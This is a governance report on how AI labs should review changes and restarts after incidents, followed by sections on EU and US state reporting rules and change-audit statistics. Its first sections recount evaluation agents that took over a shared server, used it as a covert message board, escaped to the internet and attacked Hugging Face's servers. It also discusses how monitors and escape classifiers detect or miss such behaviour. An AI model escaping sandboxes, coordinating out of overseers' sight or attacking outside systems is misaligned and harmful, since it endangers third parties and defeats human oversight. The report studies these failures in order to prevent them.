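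Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team or say who the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

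Responders found the message board in June because the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents could now have known that models had taken over a server. But OpenAI says it was still not apparent to them that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Neither the responders' discovery nor another team's sighting of the board in May informed the leaders' view of the incident in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both sightings among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

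OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident, and it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" that day. In its report, OpenAI does not say who gave the approval, what that person knew, or whether anyone consulted safety staff first. The three outside investigators did not look into this because they had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident.

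The earliest runs in the investigators' records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

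OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July they found evidence that their own agents were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

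### What the repair left in place

To fix the flaw that responders had found, OpenAI staff removed a shared password from new workloads (separate jobs run on the research computers), blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the server's developer. But the agents then found another flaw that nobody had known about, and a reviewer could not have been expected to identify it in advance.

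A reviewer could, however, have asked why the agents were attacking the server at all. Most of the likely reasons still applied on 7 July:

- **Some tasks may have been impossible.** No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- **The agents had a lot of time.** OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. Some ran for several days.
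- **They still shared a server.** The rebuilt server gave agents in separate sandboxes something in common, as the old one had.
- **The main model had learned from the earlier fault.** OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board and the route to the internet existed. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but not what the model had learned.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook because the people who repair servers are usually not the people who train models. A restart review therefore has to cover both the servers and the model training.

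The check also has to cover anything the incident left behind. In a separate test on 19 July, a different research model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator control.

It is hard to say whether a safety review would have prevented the attack. A reviewer who knew about the message board might have insisted on separate servers or a much smaller first run, but one who knew only that OpenAI had found and blocked a flaw might well have approved the restart. The notice for a restart should therefore go to everyone who has worked on the system in recent weeks, with a request to add anything odd they have seen.

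### Clearing one workload at a time

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI's conditions for a restart cover the environment, the network, the prompt, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations.

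This process is slow. On 18 August, many of OpenAI's workloads were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure environments, and its largest training run was also on hold. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. That order is reasonable, but the safety and alignment work needs just as strict a review as the rest, since safety tests are often the ones that run without safeguards.

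Clearing workloads individually also depends on knowing what is running. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint from that family, which had been receiving little traffic.

OpenAI has also promised to write down which events staff must escalate, based on severity. Its three examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to get past another company's security controls. The May sighting fits the first two, as does the activity that responders traced on 27 June. Under such a rule, the person on call does not have to decide alone whether strange behaviour matters.

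The same plan promises to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its restoration, but the published version does not name a person or post for any of these. As with a training run, many people should be able to pause an evaluation, but only the safety team should be able to approve its restart. The head of that team is a sensible approver, with a named deputy for nights and holidays.

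### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

The new rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, when responders identified the activity as real but did not think they needed to stop it. Under it, a team can't keep a run going by arguing that a real breach is harmless. However, the rule applies only to likely violations of a "critical security boundary", so its effect depends on which boundaries the company lists as critical. Staff might not have put suspicious activity inside the research network in that category.

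OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up a concern, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone has to pause it. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough there, though a more capable model may work faster.

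OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate doesn't show how well it would detect something new. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to a page. A company that runs tests overnight needs this, because otherwise a test continues even when nobody answers.

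Anthropic says a classifier in its test environments blocks any escape attempt it detects before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for a human decision. This is faster than paging someone, but a security test can look a lot like an attack, so the classifier will probably end some legitimate attempts. If staff leave those attempts out of the results, they may underestimate the model, because the missing attempts could be its most persistent ones. They should report the number of stopped runs alongside the score.

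### Testing the repair before the restart

OpenAI tested its repairs much more thoroughly after the September breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had its own agents attack the research environment, then patched software and tightened network restrictions before resuming training on 1 October.

The only comparable July entry in OpenAI's timeline is for 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The timeline does not record who made the attempts or whether they were a test. Three failures are very weak evidence in any case, because a method that worked one time in three would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

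Even a large trial can miss a rare escape. If *n* independent agents try to escape and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). For a trial of 1,000 agents with no escapes, that limit is 0.3 per cent. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the July restart. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 20,000 agents would produce about 60 escapes. If the agents can communicate, a single escape may be enough to let all of them escape.

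A company should increase the number of agents in steps, perhaps tenfold at most each time, and look for signs of probing as well as successful escapes. Probing is much more common than escape, so a small trial is more likely to detect it. The company should also split the agents into groups that share no servers, to limit how far one agent's discovery can spread.

A good result from the company's own test leaves some doubt. OpenAI said its agents had not found a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out a route that takes more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits whose staff had investigated the July attack, found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have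 let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Whoever approves a restart should ask for a test by someone who did not make the repair.

### When a partner runs the test

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a partner's misconfiguration had given Claude models internet access, so they did not need to break out of the test environment. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In one of Anthropic's cases, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder for the model to identify what it was allowed to attack.

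Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments in April and spent much of the spring improving its security, but it admits the security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It found misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. An incident at one partner is therefore a good reason to check every similar environment before restarting any of them.

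Anthropic has since resumed outside tests and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before a run, the model examines the sandbox for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It must stop and report if it succeeds.
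- The partner confirms that each task can be solved in principle.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model breaks a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Verification before every evaluation checks for connections that somebody left open. It would very probably have prevented the July incidents, since a program inside the sandbox can try to reach a public website in seconds. But it would have done little at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed and the agents went through another server. A partner therefore also needs the escape test, which checks for connections that nobody knew about.

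Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. This helps guard against unreported changes, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies whatever the network settings are. If someone opens a connection by mistake, a statement that the model has no internet access becomes false, and the model may conclude that the real systems it can see are part of a simulation. Anthropic's preliminary investigation suggests that this kind of reasoning contributed to the incidents.

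The requirement that tasks be solvable is harder to meet, because a developer wants some tasks that no current model can solve, and these can be hard to tell from impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, more than the 22 per cent that OpenAI's models never solved. If nobody has a working solution to a task, the partner could limit how long the model may try it and watch those runs more closely.

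Some tests need internet access, so isolation can't protect outsiders. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that was meant to give it access. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. If they can't, they should not run the test.

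Anthropic did not say how it would check that partners keep their commitments. If a partner reaches the model through the developer's own service, the developer can check by issuing an access key for each evaluation and activating it only after receiving the results of that day's isolation test. The agreement should also require the partner to report any change made to the environment after the test.

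### A restart checklist

The person responsible for the workload should complete this checklist and attach the evidence. The checklist draws on both companies' remedies and on the gaps in OpenAI's July restart. If any answer is "no" or "I don't know", the workload stays paused until the safety team agrees on another way to control the risk.

1. **Cause:** Do we know what caused the incident, including why the model behaved as it did?
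2. **Earlier warnings:** Have we asked everyone who worked on the system what they noticed, and passed their answers to the person who will approve the restart?
3. **Repairs:** Have we listed every change that staff made during the emergency, and decided which ones should stay?
4. **The model:** Have we checked whether it trained while the fault existed, and what it may have learned?
5. **Leftovers:** Have we removed any accounts, files and passwords that the model created or obtained, and accounted for every running copy of it?
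6. **Isolation:** Has software tested the sandbox's connections today, and has a capable model tried to escape from the repaired version under supervision?
7. **Shared services:** Have we separated agents that are not supposed to communicate, or tested that they can't?
8. **Tasks:** Can every task be solved as intended? If we aren't sure, have we limited the time that a model can spend on it?
9. **Prompt:** Does it give the limits as instructions, and do the names of invented targets differ from those of real organisations?
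10. **Monitoring:** Does it cover every run, and will the run stop if nobody answers an alert?
11. **Scale:** Will we start with a small number of agents, and have we agreed which results would prevent an increase?
12. **Independent test:** Has someone who did not make the repairs tested them?
13. **Partners:** If another organisation runs the environment, has it sent us the same evidence?
14. **Approval:** Has the named member of the safety team approved this workload in writing, with an expiry date and a list of the changes that would require a new approval?

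## Telling regulators about a change

Suppose an engineer lets a released model reason for longer before it answers. If this makes the model much better at hacking, EU rules can require her company to reassess the model and update a report for the regulator before customers get the new version. The company's lawyers can't start that work until somebody tells them about the change, which the engineer may think of as a performance setting.

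None of the rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in the EU, California, New York or Illinois appears to require operations staff to notify an internal safety team before a change. The rules require the company to assess risks, publish reports and follow its own procedures, but mostly leave it to decide how staff tell each other about changes. They create a need for internal notice only indirectly, because a company that learns of a change too late will miss its legal deadlines. The US rule for chemical plants goes further and requires written procedures for managing changes.

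### When the EU requires an updated report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter, and Meta as one that declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more questions from the Commission, including about how it has modified its models.

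A company that has signed must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

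- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools and computing power have changed materially, or will.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

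The Code covers changes that have not happened yet, so the duty can begin while a change is still a plan. A legal team that hears about changes only when they are ready for release may already be late.

The Model Report must include the system prompt, but rewording the prompt requires an update to the report only if it undermines the case for the model's safety. Restoring the last assessed version shouldn't normally require an update, so the Code need not delay an emergency rollback.

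In most cases the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if it deliberately changes a model and offers the changed version on the market, it must complete both the updated report and a full risk assessment before the release. For a full assessment, staff identify the model's risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add protections if they are not. They can reuse earlier work that is still valid. Testing is the longest step, because the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

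The company must give the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company that approves an update on a Friday and releases the model on Monday can wait until the following Friday to send the report. The Code requires the company to do the work before the release, but it doesn't guarantee the AI Office time to read the report first. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

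### The six-monthly update and the exemption for safer models

A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. Like the six-month rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy, this should catch small changes that add up. The company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

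The reference model must be one that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The company must also know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A second model then qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause harm.
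2. The second model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company can disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

As with the like-for-like test at chemical plants, this can miss a change that benchmark scores don't reveal. The third condition helps, but only with differences the company knows about. If engineers give the model a new tool without telling anyone, the safety team could wrongly claim the exemption in good faith.

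A reference model can also lose its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than the company thought. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped, so the safety team needs a list of the models that rely on each reference model.

### How OpenAI reads the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes its public account of how it applies these rules. The wording differs from the Code's in several places.

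| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly duty | Send an updated report, unless an exemption applies | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exemption for an unchanged model | Abilities, tendencies and access have not changed | Abilities have not "materially" changed |
| Change in use or integration | Use or integration changes materially | Use or integration materially increases risk |
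| Deliberate change to a model on the market | Finish the assessment and the report before release | No explicit deadline |

OpenAI has signed the Code, and it may have more exact internal rules than the framework, which is a public summary. But an engineer who read only the summary could conclude that a new tool doesn't matter as long as the model itself is no more capable. A company should base its internal triggers on the Code's text.

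### California

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can bring a model under the law. If a company uses 9.6 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and then adds 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. Someone has to track the total, and the engineers running the extra training may not know how close the model already is to the threshold.

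A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

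The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to require a report. This lets companies adapt the test to their own models, but it also lets them set a high threshold for reporting. OpenAI's framework explains when it will update its EU report but doesn't appear to contain a separate test for California.

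A model counts as deployed when a developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose of doing so is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving an outside tester access to a modified model therefore doesn't require a report. It's less clear whether testing the model on ordinary customers does, since a company could call that an evaluation even though the customers are just using the product. The legal team should decide whether a report is required before the test begins.

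The law also covers models that only a company's own staff use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Like the quarterly reports that stock exchanges send the SEC, these summaries give little warning of a fast change. The state may not hear of a change at all if nobody inside the company has assessed its risk.

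SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. A change that caused a model to flatter its users would probably not affect the risk summaries. It could still require a transparency report if it met the company's own test for a substantial modification.

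### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version did not require a transparency report, but legislators amended it to follow California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers must now publish one before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that their frameworks must also describe how they decide what counts as a substantial modification. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a new office within the state's financial services department can make rules to implement the act. The office could perhaps clarify what "substantial modification" means, which would help legal teams that currently have to rely on their own company's test.

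Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises it as requiring transparency reports before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The simplest way to satisfy all three states is to publish the report before releasing the model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

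The main new requirement in Illinois is that large developers must undergo an annual audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the US. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied, so the audit could cover internal notices if the developer's framework relies on them. Even if the framework doesn't, a developer that can't produce a record of its changes will have trouble showing that it reported the substantial ones.

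### Duties inside the company

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an independent safety team. It calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level, including to operational teams, and to give those responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. One accepted way to do this includes appointing an executive who monitors risk management and doesn't also run research or product development. But the Code doesn't require engineers to tell that executive anything before making a change.

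Companies must also keep a record of the main decisions in their risk management and show it to the AI Office on request. A well-kept queue of pre-change notices could supply much of that record.

California requires large developers to adopt internal governance practices that ensure they follow their frameworks. They must also let certain employees anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and update the person who reported it every month. This protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and the engineer making a change may not be one of them. It lets them raise a concern but doesn't require anyone to announce a routine change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois added stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reporting. These also concern reports of wrongdoing or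 danger.

A company can, however, turn its own notification duty into a legal one. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework that a safety team will approve every new network connection for a frontier model, opening one without approval could break the law. If it later drops the promise, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

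The $1 million penalty is small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue given the $500 million minimum. It may still encourage lawyers to keep the framework vague, because a company can't easily break a promise to review changes "as appropriate". A regulator or auditor would learn more from a short list of changes that always need approval. A company that requires those approvals has less to fear from publishing the list.

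### One change under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million has signed the EU Code and released a frontier model in the EU and the US. It plans to train the model further to improve its coding. The dates and test scores below are invented, and all the dates except the last are in 2027.

| Date | What the company does | Which duties arise |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | The research team sends the safety team a notice of the planned training and copies in the legal team. | No law requires this notice. The EU duty to update may already have begun if the team has good reason to expect a material gain in hacking ability. |
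| 10 September | A quick test finds that the new version completes 45 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, up from 20 per cent. The safety team tells the legal team that day. | EU: a full assessment and an updated Model Report before release. US states: the legal team must decide whether the model is "substantially modified". |
| 13 September to 8 October | Evaluators test the new version for 20 business days. | EU: this is part of the full assessment. |
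| 30 September | Staff are already using the new version for research. | California and Illinois: a summary of any internal-use assessment, if the company's reporting schedule falls on this date. |
| 15 October | After a week of drafting, the company approves the updated Model Report. | EU: the five-day deadline for sending it starts to run. |
| 18 October | The company publishes its transparency report and then releases the new version. | California, New York and Illinois: the report has to be out by now. |
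| 22 October | The company sends the updated Model Report. | EU: this is the last day to do so. |
| April 2028 | The company sends another update. | EU: the six-monthly duty, unless an exemption applies. |

A regulator may hear about the new version before the public does, because staff often start using a model weeks before its release. The legal team therefore needs to know both when internal use will begin and when the model will be released.

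The testing and drafting take 25 business days, so the legal team needs at least five weeks' notice before the release. A sixth week would leave time to repeat a failed test. If the researchers had told nobody until Monday 11 October, the same work would have lasted until 12 November and delayed the release by four weeks. The delay could be shorter if much of the earlier assessment still applied, since the Code's 20 days are an example of an adequate period, not a fixed minimum.

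A company in a hurry might release the new version in the US first, because the state laws set no comparable period for testing. The lack of a required period would be a poor reason to test less. A US-first release would also leave two versions of the model in service, and staff would have to make sure European customers didn't get the new one by mistake.

The research team's notice should give the exact model version, where the company offers it, the expected gain in capability, the amount of computing power, and the planned dates for internal use and release. The safety team can then judge how much the model has changed, and the legal team can decide what the company has to report, so the research team doesn't have to work out which laws apply. If the safety and legal teams disagree about whether a gain is material, the company should start the full assessment before they settle it, because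 it can stop the tests early but can't recover time lost by waiting.

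## Finding out whether the duty is kept and whether it works

A company can find out within weeks whether its engineers send the required notices, but learning whether the notices prevent harm is much harder. Most of the published evidence on that comes from chemical plants and ordinary software, and some of it suggests that outside approval slows teams down without making their changes safer.

### Counting the changes that nobody reported

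An engineer who bypasses the duty sends no notice, so an auditor who reads only the notices will miss the bypass. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, describes four cases from the EU's database of major chemical accidents in which, by his reading, plant staff had not used their review procedure at all. In one, an electrician died after staff had made many changes to a process. Laughland's consulting firm advised a UK power station to tour the plant and audit its work orders (records of maintenance jobs).

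An AI company should likewise start from its log of edits to code, settings, permissions and training tasks. The log may have gaps, because people can change a setting directly on a server without leaving an entry. Software can find many of these changes by copying the firewall rules, access lists and model versions every night and listing any difference that the log doesn't explain.

Suppose the log for one quarter contains 10,000 changes, and software finds that 2,000 of them are on the company's list of reportable changes. The auditor picks 150 of the 2,000 at random and checks whether the safety team received notice of each change before it took effect. The team received no advance notice of six. The bypass rate in the sample is 6/150, or 4 per cent, which suggests about 80 bypasses in the quarter.

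Another random sample could easily have contained four bypasses or nine. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the rate in the sample (0.04), *n* is the sample size (150), and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.5 per cent, or from 37 to 169 bypasses. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the auditor finds no bypasses, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for none in 150 still goes up to 2.5 per cent.

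A sample of 150 is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to track modest progress. If the next quarter's sample contains three bypasses, the rate seems to have halved, but the new interval (0.7 to 5.7 per cent) overlaps most of the old one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 4 to 2 per cent, the auditor would need more than 1,100 changes in each sample. Requiring engineers to enter the notice's number with each change would be easier, because software could then check all 2,000. The auditor could spend her time checking whether each notice described the change the engineer made.

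She also has to sample the 8,000 changes that the software did not pick out. If she reads 200 of these and finds two that needed a notice and had none, the rate is 1 per cent, which suggests another 80 or so bypasses, about as many as in the first group. This estimate is very rough, with an interval from about 22 to 286, but it is the only one that tests the list. She should judge each change without seeing how the engineer screened it.

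The bypass rate counts an unreported spelling correction in a prompt the same as an unreported hole in a sandbox. The auditor should therefore check every change that needed approval, not just a sample, and ask the engineer about each bypass she finds. The likely answers resemble what Laughland found. Plant staff he interviewed saw procedures with many signatures as bureaucratic and "just want[ed] to get the job done", and his firm's audits often found that a company had never clearly defined what counted as a change. If engineers did not know that a change was reportable, the company needs a clearer list of reportable changes, and punishing them would only make the next audit harder.

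The audit also has to cover partners who run tests for the company. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed more than a million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019. According to the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, most of the firms did not track their suppliers' changes, though such changes caused 22 per cent of the supplier incidents that regulated firms reported that year.

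A company's internal auditors could run the audit, as could an outside evaluator with access to the log. Operations staff and the safety team should not run it, since a bad result would embarrass both.

### Measures besides the bypass rate

A low bypass rate doesn't show that anyone read the notices. The measures below cover more of the process, but staff can improve their results on every one without making any change safer.

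| Measure | What a bad result may mean | How staff can game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late notices | Engineers treat the notice as paperwork | They send an empty notice early and fill it in later | Count from the time the notice was complete, and take the time of the change from the log |
| Emergency changes as a share of all changes | A team is avoiding the queue | Staff record real emergencies as routine, or put off an urgent fix | Read a sample of both kinds |
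| Reviews that altered anything | If almost none did, reviewers may be approving everything | Reviewers ask for trivial edits | Count only alterations to the change or its safeguards |
| Dismissed warnings later proved right | Reviewers dismiss warnings too easily | Nobody re-examines dismissals, so none prove wrong | Have a second reviewer examine a random sample |
| Time to answer a notice | The safety team is overloaded | Reviewers approve without reading, or stop the clock with needless questions | Plant a few flawed notices |

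Other industries can give a rough idea of what is normal. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 per cent of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. An AI company near the higher figure should find out whether its systems are fragile or its reviewers are slow. The firms' change advisory boards, committees that review major changes, approved more than 90 per cent of the changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. The FCA thought this raised doubts about the boards' value. It may also mean that engineers corrected their plans before the meeting, so the share of reviews that altered something is more informative than the share of refusals.

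If managers reward staff for improving a number, it may improve for the wrong reason. Laughland mentions a company whose count of uncompleted change reviews fell from 120 to zero by 2007. Staff may have done the reviews properly, or they may have signed many of them in a hurry. *Auditing MOC* (2018), a conference presentation, gives a reason to suspect hurried signatures. It reports that quality checks on management of change often verify only that staff ticked certain boxes at the right time.

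Wrongly dismissed warnings are the hardest to measure because somebody has to recheck the dismissals to find them. Anthropic learned that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags on training tasks, but a company that never rechecks would record no such errors.

### How many accidents begin with a change

Even perfect compliance would achieve little if changes rarely caused accidents. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment and software that keep machinery within safe limits. It gave each incident one primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the results:

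- inadequate specification: 44 per cent
- changes after commissioning, when the system was already in service: 20 per cent
- design and implementation: 15 per cent
- operation and maintenance: 15 per cent
- installation and commissioning: 6 per cent.

A fifth of 34 is only seven incidents. Even if HSE had chosen the 34 at random, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 37 per cent. But HSE used the cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the cases may not be typical. They are also old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from the first edition of 1995, though HSE considers the lessons still valid. *Learning from incidents* (2002) describes work HSE commissioned towards a successor with more incidents.

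Larger studies disagree widely about how often changes are to blame. In *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 630 chemical accidents from databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. They identified 1,633 causes, of which 149 (9.1 per cent) were failures in management of change. This ranked sixth, behind failures in hazard analysis, operating procedures, employee participation, training and equipment maintenance. The paper calls the 9.1 per cent a share of accidents, but it is a share of causes. If no accident had more than one of the 149 failures, they contributed to about 24 per cent of the accidents.

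Laughland found only 4 explicit cases among 891 reports (under 0.5 per cent) in the same European database that supplied some of Piong and colleagues' accidents. He found this hard to believe and thought the entries were generally very poor. Piong and colleagues also repeat an earlier paper's claim that 80 per cent of large accidents trace back to management of change, which their own count does not support. The differences probably come mostly from how each researcher sorted the accidents. An investigator could correctly file the Flixborough pipe under design, hazard analysis, staffing or change.

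Of the 149 failures, 68 involved changes that somebody had requested, for example to raise production. Another 46 followed a breakdown, and 15 involved temporary changes. So about two-fifths of the failures happened when staff were making repairs or temporary changes, often in a hurry to restart. An AI company should therefore audit its emergency changes and restarts especially closely.

Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, found less reason to worry about changes. The American Chemistry Council sponsored their study, which covered 79 serious incidents from official investigations and companies' internal reports. Design, preventive maintenance and protective safeguards ranked highest, and management of change was not among the nine factors ranked. However, the ranking used only the top five factors at each of three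 levels of severity, so it would have left out a factor that came sixth at every level.

Inspectors find problems with management of change more consistently. After an explosion killed 15 workers at a Texas City refinery in 2005, OSHA began a special programme of refinery inspections, spending about 1,000 hours on each. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) covers 14 refineries and 348 citations for breaches of the rule on hazardous processes. Nearly 80 per cent of these fell under five parts of the rule, including management of change.

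The US board that investigates chemical accidents published figures for a longer period of the programme, in which management of change accounted for 92 citations, or 9 per cent (CSB, 2012). In 39 of these, the refinery had not established or implemented a procedure, although the rule had required one since 1992. Clarke (2019), an insurance engineer for nearly 25 years, writes in *Common Failures in Management of Change* that he doubts he sees any part of process safety abused more often than management of change, except perhaps work permits.

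These figures suggest that changes cause a noticeable share of serious accidents, and that a legal duty to review changes doesn't ensure that companies do so. They can't be used to calculate how often plants bypass review, because nobody counted the changes that plants reviewed properly. They also don't measure how many accidents the reviews prevented, since accident databases only include accidents that happened.

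### The evidence against outside approval

Researchers on software delivery have looked more directly at whether approval helps. DORA, a research programme that surveys software workers about how their organisations build and release software, compared teams that needed outside approval, from a change advisory board or a senior manager, with teams that did not. *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval made software delivery worse, and that DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

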